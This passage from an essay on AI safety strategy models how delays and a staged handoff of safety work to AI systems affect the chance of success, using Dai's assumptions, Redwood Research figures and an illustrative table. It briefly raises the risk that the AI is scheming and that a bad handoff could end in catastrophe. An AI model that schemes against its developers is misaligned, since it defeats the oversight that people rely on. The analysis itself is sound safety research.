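In this example, six months of human work raise the chance of solving all four problems from 6 to only 7 percent. If AI does the work ten times as fast, six months raise the chance to 17 percent, and if it works 30 times as fast, to 46 percent. A short delay can therefore achieve a lot even on Dai's assumptions, provided that AI speeds up work on every problem. If work on one of the four still moves at human speed, the chances with AI fall from 17 to 14 percent and from 46 to 29 percent.

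Dai expects this kind of imbalance and has long warned that AI may be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at mathematics and code. He would like to use an early pause to correct this, so that AI could help more during a later one. He sees no reason to assume there can be only one pause.

Some steps also take a fixed amount of time, so the value of extra time depends on whether it is enough to finish a step. In the handoff example, a developer with the fastest reviews needs 116 days to test the AI, repair a fault and test again. If its window lasts 90 days, 20 extra days help little, but 26 are enough to complete the repair and the second test.

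### Time before the handoff and time after it

A developer that plans a handoff also has to divide its lead time between preparing the AI systems and letting them work afterwards. Redwood Research expects that nobody will know how much time the systems need, so developers will have to guess.

Suppose the lead is six months, the handoff has a 40 percent chance of a good start without preparation, and every two months of preparation halves the chance of a bad start. For the case where the handoff starts well and one month of lead remains, the table uses Redwood's tentative figure of 90 percent. The other figures are invented.

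| Months before handoff | Months after | Good start | Success after a good start | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 70% | 98% | 69% |
| 3 | 3 | 79% | 97% | 76% |
| 4 | 2 | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 1 | 89% | 90% | 80% |
| 6 | 0 | 93% | 50% | 46% |

In this example, most of the lead is best spent on preparation, but spending all of it that way is the worst choice in the table. If the estimates are right, keeping one month in reserve gives almost the same chance of success as keeping two. If the AI systems need more time than expected, so that they succeed 70 percent of the time with one month and 90 percent with two, the overall chance of success is 63 percent with one month in reserve and more than 76 percent with two. Uncertainty about the estimates is therefore a reason to keep the larger reserve.

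The two periods also affect each other. AI systems that start with weak judgment may have to improve themselves first, or check each other's work many times, and both use up the lead. If their initial quality is below some level, extra time doesn't help, because a bad start can result directly in catastrophe. Time held in reserve can make up for slightly rushed preparation, but not for failing to find out whether the AI is scheming.

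A smaller reserve would be enough if the AI systems could gain more time themselves, but it would be risky to count on this before anyone has seen them do it. A delay that also holds back rivals is more dependable, because it gives people time to prepare without using up the lead.

If the developer hands safety work over to the AI in stages, people can spend the same month both testing the AI and having it do the work, until they become too slow to keep up.
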